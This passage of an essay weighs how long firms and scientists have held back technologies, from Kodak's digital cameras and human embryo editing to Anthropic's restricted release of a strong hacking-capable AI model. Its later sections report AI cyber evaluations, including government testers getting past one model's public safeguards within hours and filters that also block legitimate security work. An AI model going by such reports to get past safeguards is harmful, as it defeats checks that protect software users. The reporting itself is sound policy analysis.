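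Two years later Kodak was selling a professional digital camera anyway. The DCS of 1991 was a Nikon camera with a Kodak sensor in the back and a cable to a storage unit that the photographer carried on a shoulder strap. Kodak sold 987 of them, mostly to news photographers and others who could not wait for film to be developed.

| Year | Camera | Pixels | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Sasson's prototype | 10,000, black and white | Not for sale |
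| 1990 | Dycam Model 1 | 90,000, black and white | $1,000 |
| 1991 | Kodak DCS | 1.3 million | $20,000 or more |
| 1994 | Apple QuickTake 100, made by Kodak | 300,000 | $750 |
| 1995 | Casio QV-10 | 77,000 | 65,000 yen |
| 1999 | Nikon Coolpix 950 | 2.1 million | $1,000 |
| 2003 | Canon Digital Rebel | 6.3 million | $900 without a lens |

Consumers could not buy a camera with two million pixels, Sasson's threshold, for $1,000 until about 1999. The cheap digital cameras of the mid-1990s, of which Kodak made one of the first, took pictures good enough for a computer screen but not for a decent print. If Kodak had been holding back a good, affordable camera, its rivals should have released one years before it did. Sony is the most useful comparison, because it made electronics and had no film business to protect. In 1981 it showed a filmless camera that recorded still frames of analogue video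 on a disk, but it did not sell consumers a digital camera until 1996.

Kodak's restraint delayed the digital camera by up to two years, from 1989 to 1991, for the few professional photographers who could have afforded one. For everybody else the delay was close to zero. This estimate counts only finished cameras. If Kodak had feared less for its film business, it might also have worked harder on cheap sensors throughout the 1980s and brought every date in the table forward. But the price of sensors and memory depended on the semiconductor industry, in which Kodak was a small player, so it seems Kodak could have gained a year or two at most.

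### Patents without a gate

By 2005 Kodak was selling more digital cameras in the United States than any other company, so it had not ignored the technology. But it made little or no money on them, after a century of high profits from film. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, argued in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that film had protected the company because very few firms could manufacture it, whereas almost any electronics firm could assemble a digital camera from purchased parts. Shih is defending his own period in charge, but the number of electronics firms that entered the market supports his argument. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

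Kodak's patents brought in more money than its cameras. It earned more than $3 billion from licensing its digital imaging patents in the decade before its bankruptcy, including $550 million from Samsung and $414 million from LG. Kodak applied for Sasson's original patent in 1977 and received it in 1978, so under American law it had expired by 1997, when few people owned a digital camera. Estrin's article is therefore wrong to credit that patent with earning billions until 2007. The patent in the Samsung and LG disputes was a later one, on previewing a moving image before taking a still picture.

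Licensing made rivals' cameras slightly more expensive but did not keep them from the public. A patent owner can instead force a rival out of the market, as Polaroid had done to Kodak. Kodak started selling instant cameras in 1976, and Polaroid sued. A court found that Kodak had infringed Polaroid's patents and ordered it out of the business in January 1986. Kodak later paid Polaroid $925 million, and the millions of people who had bought its instant cameras could no longer get film for them.

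## Embryo editing and the technologies nobody released

We know that leading firms withheld chatbots, image generators, e-cigarettes and answering machines partly because these technologies all eventually reached the public. Historians took an interest in British American Tobacco's Ariel, which was patented in a contractor's name, because e-cigarettes later succeeded. If nobody had ever sold an e-cigarette, the patent would still be obscure.

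This makes restraint look weaker than it is. Suppose firms hold back 100 technologies, and rivals eventually release 60 of them while the other 40 are never released. If half of the released technologies become known but only a tenth of the unreleased ones do, a historian will find 30 cases in which restraint failed and four in which it lasted. Restraint will seem to have failed 88% of the time instead of the true 60%. Estimates of delay are distorted too, because a list of finished cases leaves out every technology that firms are still withholding.

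Collecting only unreleased technologies creates the opposite problem, since many of them never worked or had no buyers. Editing human embryos to start pregnancies is a useful case because one scientist has done it, companies want to do it, and the rest of the field has held back.

### The calls for restraint and the first births

In 2012 scientists worked out how to use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. Editing an embryo with it can change every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. In March 2015 one group of scientists, writing in Nature, asked colleagues to stop editing human embryos even for research. Another group, writing in Science, asked them not to start pregnancies with edited embryos during public discussion of the matter. That spring a Chinese team reported editing embryos that could not have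 developed into babies, and even this caused an international uproar, as MPR News' *Breaking taboo, Swedish scientist seeks to edit DNA of healthy human embryos* (2016) recalled. The March appeals had no legal force, and neither did the statement from an international summit in Washington that December, which called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

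In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although fertility clinics already had a safe way to keep a father's infection from his children. A third child followed. According to Zimmer (2026), he says all three are healthy, but nobody has independently evaluated them. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

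Many laboratories could use CRISPR by 2018, and one willing scientist was enough to break the field's restraint, which is consistent with the unilateralist's curse. ChatGPT ended Google's restraint, but his experiment did not end other scientists' restraint, because they learned from his case that they could go to prison.

Less than a year after the births, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he would follow He Jiankui, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The key to ethical human germline editing is ‘slow science’* (2019). Russia's health ministry said such work was premature, and Rebrikov has reported no births. Eight years after He's announcement, no clinic openly offers embryo editing, though somebody may have done it secretly.

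### How much of the wait is restraint

He Jiankui's method was not ready for patients. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos that carried one faulty copy of a gene involved in sight. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome. In June 2026 Egli's team reported much better results with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Zimmer reported that the researchers altered two genes and did not find the extensive damage seen earlier, but some embryos were still mosaics, with the edit in only some cells. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* adds that the team found unintended edits. The centre campaigns against heritable editing, but Egli also says that many questions about side effects remain open.

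Mosaics are a particular problem because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, and those cells may be correctly edited while others are not. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes the biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who thinks the right group could solve this problem for particular diseases in a few years, at great expense.

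The delay under the delay rule therefore depends on which procedure counts as the product. If He's crude procedure counts, restraint has kept it from the public for eight years so far. If only a reasonably safe procedure counts, the direct delay is zero, because nobody has had one to withhold. Restraint has presumably slowed the research too, and a safe procedure might exist by now without it, but there is no good way to estimate how many years this added.

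Embryo editing was also easier to hold back because there was little medical demand for it. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing has a clear advantage only when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year fit that description. But sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of couples whose embryos would all inherit sickle cell disease.

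A larger market would have to come from enhancement. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that most people in the room wanted "a smarter baby". But intelligence depends on very many genes, and Egli thinks no one could edit more than about five in one embryo.

### The companies that want to go ahead

Mikhalchenko said that in six years in the field he had seen no sign of anyone trying to bring embryo editing into clinical use, until several companies appeared in 2025. None of them has announced a pregnancy.

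| Company | Stated plan | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Find out whether newer editing tools can safely correct serious inherited diseases | Research stage in April 2026 |
| Manhattan Genomics | Edit embryos to prevent inherited diseases | Stopped work at the end of 2025 |
| Origin Genomics, its successor | The same aim, working only in the United States | Testing gene repair in cells in September 2026 |
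| Bootstrap Bio | Remove inherited diseases and enhance traits, including intelligence | Raising money in June 2025; website still promoting the plan in April 2026 |

Lucas Harrington, the founder of Preventive, announced $30 million in funding, the largest known investment in the field, and promised not to rush, according to a report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. The Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Long told KQED that the company's backers include the family office of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. She added that Preventive's executives had privately said they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease. Harrington called that inaccurate and said there would be no baby until the company had done enough laboratory research. The Journal also reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

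Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, told NPR in *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* that she wanted to do the work "in the light". The company broke up within months. Her co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, said they fell out over an entity Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Tie launched Origin Genomics in March 2026, and that September she was still arguing that the American ban should be reconsidered, according to WMRA's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026).

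Bootstrap Bio, slightly older than the others, was about 18 months old when Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) described its fundraising. Its co-founder Chase Denecke has suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras.

Estimates of how soon anyone could start a pregnancy with an edited embryo vary widely. Berry thought that with enough money it could probably happen abroad in 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. Three professional societies wrote that research into the risks would take "much more than a decade". The estimates differ partly because Berry was estimating when somebody could do it, while the societies were estimating when anybody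 would know it was safe.

### Law, funding and professional standing

For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider of roughly 100 words to its annual spending bills that forbids the FDA to consider trials involving edited embryos, so nobody in the United States can lawfully take the last step of starting a pregnancy with one. In the version of the delay rule that includes a barrier to the market, the rider sets *G*, the month in which rivals gain access. Congress has so far postponed *G* one year at a time. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" while people debated whether the ban should be permanent.

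The rider does not apply in Honduras or the Emirates. Tie also hopes to get around it in the United States through state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. That looks difficult because most of these laws cover only treatments that have completed a first safety trial in people, and the rider prevents the FDA from allowing one.

Funding rules act earlier, by making a working method take longer to develop. The federal government does not pay for research on human embryos, so Egli's next experiments will depend on money from Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening and has told parents to "have your best baby". The lack of public money has probably slowed the work, but it has also given companies that hope to sell the result more influence over what researchers study.

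Professional standing affects whether qualified people will take part. An embryo-editing company needs geneticists, a fertility clinic and usually a licence for the tools. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing, forbids its licensees to use its CRISPR technologies for heritable changes. In 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two allied groups called for a ten-year moratorium. ISCT (2025) gave misplaced cuts and mosaic embryos as safety reasons. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) also argues for waiting at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need as well as safety concerns. The biologist Paul Knoepfler wants a rolling ten-year moratorium.

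Until about 2024, disapproval seems to have been the main restraint on embryo editing, and hardly any respected scientist wanted to be involved. That disapproval has since weakened. Preventive's team includes a co-inventor of prime editing, another of the newer methods, and Manhattan Genomics recruited well-known fertility researchers. The companies now have money and scientists, and Manhattan Genomics campaigned to change the rider, which suggests that the law has become the main obstacle. The law also deters some people whom disapproval does not. He Jiankui ignored his colleagues' objections, and Rebrikov was prepared to do the same, but Rebrikov apparently would not go ahead without his government's permission.

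### Other valuable technologies that people left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) disputes the idea that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, and gives the genetic modification of humans as one of her examples. AI Impacts, the research group she founded, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where people left a technology alone because it might harm others, even though they could expect to gain a great deal from it.

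Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, is the most valuable example on the list. One method is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and dates the restraint from either 1974 or 2006. Opposition among scientists has held up the research needed before deployment. One exception to the restraint is the startup Make Sunsets, which released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022, though the amount was far too small to affect the climate.

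Another example is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such a trial could have shown sooner whether covid vaccines worked, since ordinary trials have to wait for people to catch the disease. British researchers first infected volunteers with the virus in 2021, when vaccines were already in use. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from both of these cases and from nuclear power. Nuclear power fits less well, because dozens of countries use it even though people slowed it down.

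The geoengineering estimate measures the benefit to the world, not to whoever pays for the project. A company could not charge everyone who enjoyed a cooler summer, and a government that sprayed particles would get the blame for the next drought. The lack of a project may therefore be due more to a lack of profit than to restraint. A technology like ChatGPT, which can earn its owner billions, is a much harder test of restraint.

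In a comment on Grace's essay, Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, objected that her ways of slowing AI were quite different from one another, and that some were not really about slowing it. The difference affects how long a delay lasts, because a firm that withholds a finished product leaves its rivals free to finish theirs, as OpenAI found with GPT-2, while scientists who discourage a whole line of research keep everyone further from having a product. In geoengineering and embryo editing, scientists discouraged the research itself, so these cases are poor evidence that one firm could achieve a similar delay alone.

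In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interviewer asked Grace whether calls to slow down AI would mostly affect the most conscientious people. Calls to hold back on embryo editing did have that effect at first, and it took a prison sentence to deal with the researcher who ignored them.

### How close together inventors are

People who doubt that restraint can last usually argue that somebody else will soon have the same idea. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made the classic case for this in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876.

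The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber. He reported in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and 17 involved four. He argued that multiple discovery is the norm, and that many discoveries with one known discoverer would have had more discoverers if others had not dropped their work when they learned they were too late.

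In about a fifth of Merton's cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart. His list also has a selection problem, since it includes only discoveries that somebody repeated.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate how many possible discoveries nobody makes. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, where more than one person can reach for the same apple. About 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four, which is close to Merton's counts. But 368 will have only one hand on them and 368 will have none. On this model, most discoveries that are made have a single discoverer, and some that are within reach are never made.

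The model also applies when a leader keeps a discovery to itself. The number of other people who reach the same apple still averages about one, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or 63%. If only half of those people would release what they found, the average falls to 0.5 and the chance of a release to 39%. If only one in ten would, the chance is just under 10%. The model has no dates, so it cannot be used to estimate how long the public would wait. It also assumes that inventors choose their problems at random, which real inventors do not.

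Counts of multiple discovery are therefore evidence about *g*ᵢ, the time a rival needs, but they provide almost no evidence about *h*ᵢ, the time it then hesitates, because scientists normally want to publish first and nearly everyone on these lists was eager to announce the result. In June 2026 two laboratories reported base editing of human embryos within weeks of each other. Egli's team was studying whether the method could alter genes safely, and Kathy Niakan's was switching off a gene to learn what it does in early development. The two teams had similar abilities, and neither tried to start a pregnancy.

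## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release measured against rivals

Nobody seems to have run Google's LaMDA and ChatGPT through the same test, so estimates of Google's delay depend heavily on whose account one believes. The evidence is much better for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, its closest American rival and several Chinese models that anyone can download. The results show when each rival came close to matching Mythos Preview, to within a few months and sometimes weeks.

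### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), listed eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer everyone a model of the same class once it had safeguards that could block dangerous requests.

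By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic therefore had a more definite use for the delay than OpenAI had with GPT-2. It also had a rough idea of how long the delay might last, since it estimated that another company would release a model with similar hacking skills in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

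### How quickly OpenAI caught up

On the first comparison, a rival matched Mythos Preview in about three weeks. AISI reported on 30 April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that this difference is within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, had put it at 73%, so a difference of a few points means little.

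Those exercises test one skill at a time. AISI also runs a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a model has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10. If both models had a one-in-four chance of finishing on each attempt, their totals would still differ by at least one about 80% of the time, so this result doesn't show which model is better either. The network had no active defenders, so neither result shows that the models could break into a well-protected company.

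GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. OpenAI had put safeguards on the public version and gave versions with fewer restrictions only to vetted defenders. But within six hours, AISI's researchers found a way to bypass the public safeguards for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, though AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

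The comparison turned out to be unfair to Anthropic, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview and the partners had received a stronger one. In mid-May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the stronger version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

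*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single scale and measures how far each model stood above the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models date from April, so by the central estimates OpenAI was about four months behind. If its later models stayed three months ahead of the trend, one of them would have matched Mythos Preview around August.

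The evidence from that summer roughly fits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published jointly by AISI and its American counterpart, mentions that four publicly released closed models (models whose parameters the developer keeps private) had by then finished The Last Ones. The agencies did not name the four, and one may have been Anthropic's.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Attempts finished out of 10 |
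|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, early version | Nobody outside Anthropic except testers | 3 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | Anyone, with safeguards | 2 (3 in May) |
| May | Mythos Preview, stronger version | Glasswing partners | 6 |
| July | The two best public closed models | Anyone, with safeguards | 6 and 7 |
| July | Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | Anyone | 1 |

Anthropic's forecast of six to 18 months was therefore too long if a rival had to match only the early version, and probably somewhat too long if it had to match the stronger one. AISI attributes the speed to general progress in programming and in working without supervision, which produces hacking skill as a by-product. OpenAI was making that progress anyway and did not need access to Mythos Preview or a description of how Anthropic had built it, so Anthropic's secrecy could do little to lengthen *g*ᵢ, the time a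 rival needs.

### Fable 5 and the export controls

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a modestly stronger successor to Mythos Preview that went only to the Glasswing partners. Separate AI systems check for requests to Fable 5 about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions. Outsiders it invited to break the safeguards had found no general way around them in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

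Only a week earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had stated that a general release needed safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the earlier one referred to releasing Mythos-level hacking skills to everyone, which Fable 5 does not do. Its filters block a lot of legitimate security work. On this reading, Fable 5 ended the wait for programmers, scientists and office workers, while the hacking skills stayed restricted. In October, security professionals still had to apply to Anthropic for access to them, which came in three tiers.

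Anthropic spent at least part of the nine weeks on engineering. It could have released Mythos Preview in April without the new safeguards, but it apparently had no version with them ready. Someone who thinks the model should never have been sold without safeguards would count as delay only the weeks when Fable 5 was finished but unreleased, and there may have been none.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals who were inside the United States or worked for Anthropic, so the company switched both models off for everyone, according to its statement, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the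 administration feared hostile users could get around the safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company also promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release, which gives the government some influence over how long Anthropic holds them back.

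While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, an updated hacking model for defenders. The White House raised no public objection, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum, so the result shows only that the two models were in the same class. If the government was worried about the models' level of skill, stopping one of the two companies could do little about it. Axios mentioned reports that personal clashes between Anthropic and the administration had also played a part.

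### Computing capacity and publicity

Some critics doubt that safety was the real reason for the restriction. The Decoder suggested in its article on GPT-5.5 that Anthropic might simply have lacked the computers to serve Mythos Preview to everyone. It offered no evidence, but Anthropic's terms give the idea some support. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost less than half as much, yet Anthropic still planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks, until it had enough capacity to restore it. If Anthropic was that short of capacity in June, it would have struggled to offer a more expensive model to the public in April.

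But a company that is short of computers can ration by price, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, instead of turning almost every customer away. It would also be unlikely to offer $100 million of free use. In late April the White House also urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios cited. Most likely, scarce capacity meant that Anthropic lost little revenue by restricting the model. If it could not have sold much of Mythos Preview anyway, its restraint is weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety than the $100 million figure suggests.

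The other suspicion is that the restriction was advertising. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a lot to gain from a reputation for powerful models and caution. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thought there was "something fishy" about Anthropic's figures and objected to its refusal to release details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He had already pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and on sale, and that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user (Schneier, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*).

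This is partly true of finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. A startup called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Epoch AI accepts that older models were already good at finding flaws, and that the jump in discoveries may owe a lot to a sudden rise in partners' spending on the search.

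Exploiting a flaw is a different skill from finding one, and the evidence on exploitation supports Anthropic. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's scale, which mostly measures exploitation. AISI, which has no financial reason to exaggerate, also found a clear advance. Anthropic surely enjoyed the publicity, but the danger it described was real.

### When open-weight models caught up

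The safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 work only because the companies run the models themselves. Users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model, as they could with Stable Diffusion's filter. AISI therefore treats the gap between the best closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the closed ones before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards.

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as an open one and comparing their release dates. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open model tested, GLM-5.2 from June, matched a Claude model from February on single-skill exercises, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as a Claude model from November 2025.

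When progress is fast, a lag of several months means a large gap in capability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind, about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and AISI warned that its July estimate did not show whether open models would soon improve as much.

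At first it looked as if they would not. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. AISI and CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of exploiting known flaws, it never achieved the most serious result, which the best models achieved in about 20. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the pattern. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, the model would have gained Claude's general skills but few of its advanced hacking skills, because Anthropic's filters blocked those answers. Restraint would then have delayed open-weight developers, even though it did not noticeably slow OpenAI. This is plausible, but the test results are only indirect evidence for it.

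Moonshot soon overcame whatever had held Kimi K3 back. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish its parameters by 4 November (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. AISI had built three new simulations with stronger security. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the first in 3 of 10 attempts and the second in one, while Mythos 5 finished the first in 2 and never finished the second. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI had no safeguards to remove. A successful attempt at the second simulation cost about $42, too little to deter an attacker.

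These tests are not conclusive. AISI made only 10 to 12 attempts per simulation, and it did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest. The closed models had also improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished the third simulation, but OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra did, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. AISI expects open models to reach that level during 2027.

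Moonshot also showed some restraint. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that its open release would not push the limits of what free models could do, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3, while a version trained with the material solved 90.5%. By Moonshot's count, an open model from its competitor DeepSeek solved 85.7%. If that figure is right, Moonshot's caution kept at most about five percentage points of performance from the public, because DeepSeek's model was already available.

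### Three delays

How long the restriction lasted depends on what the public was waiting for.

| What the public could use | When | Time since 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's guarded model, about as good as the early Mythos Preview (GPT-5.5) | 30 April at the latest | About 3 weeks at most |
| Anthropic's own guarded model, without the hacking skills (Fable 5) | 9 June, and again from 1 July | 9 weeks, or 12 to its return |
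| An open-weight model about as good as Mythos 5 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | November | About 7 months |

Under the delay rule, Anthropic's restraint caused the first of these delays and some of the second, but probably little of the third, because Anthropic had no plan to publish the parameters of any Mythos model and Moonshot would have needed most of those seven months whatever Anthropic did. The restriction changed who had the skills in the meantime. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April, defenders would still have had seven months before an open model caught up, but any attacker who could get past the safeguards could have used the model during that time too.

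The defenders' head start depends on how well the safeguards work. If criminals could get around GPT-5.5's safeguards as quickly as AISI did, the head start was about three weeks, or perhaps four months for the skills that only the stronger Mythos Preview had. If the safeguards mostly held, it was closer to seven months. Sceptics have pointed out that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, which is evidence for the longer figure. But that could also be because the models' skills matter less against real, defended networks than in AISI's simulations.

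### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Large companies with their own security staff used the time to find or fix flaws in their systems. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, and the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

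Companies everywhere build on open-source software, which small teams or volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019, of which it rated 6,202 as serious, according to the update quoted in skybrian's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had by then told 281 projects about 1,596 flaws, and the projects had repaired 97 of them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Maintainers were already struggling with many worthless AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

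The count had barely improved by September. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found that five months into the project only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer and 202, or 0.8%, had been repaired. That was about 105 more repairs than three and a half months earlier, or 30 a month. Maintainers had another 2,096 flaws that were not confirmed as repaired, and repairing them at that pace would take almost six years. The true position is probably better, since maintainers may repair a flaw without anyone recording it and some findings are not real flaws (Anthropic had withdrawn 245), but an open-weight model with skills similar to Mythos Preview's was only two months away.

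Faster reporting would also have been risky. Anthropic explained in its May update that, by a longstanding convention in the software industry, researchers publish a new flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a repair if one comes sooner. A project that receives a few reports should have time to repair the flaws within 90 days, well before a seven-month head start ends. But a project that receives hundreds may still have many flaws unrepaired when the details become public, and attackers can then find them without an AI model.

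By June Anthropic recognised that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, and said it would shift its support towards reporting and repairing them. Its original budget had favoured finding flaws, with up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million for the open-source groups. Credits can pay for repairs too, since Mythos Preview can write them, but a person still has to check each one. At 30 confirmed repairs a month, holding the model back for longer would have done little for open-source software unless somebody also paid for more people to check repairs.

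## Company promises to hold back only if rivals do

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this because it sets no threshold for hacking skill. Six weeks earlier, the company had rewritten the policy and dropped what many people had read as a promise to pause whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models. The company now promises to hold back only if rivals are well behind or just as careful.

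### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It listed safeguards for each level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause a model's development and release if the model was going to reach a level before the safeguards for it were ready. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review from the research organisation GovAI, that the company later called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

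The promise always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote. Many readers thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

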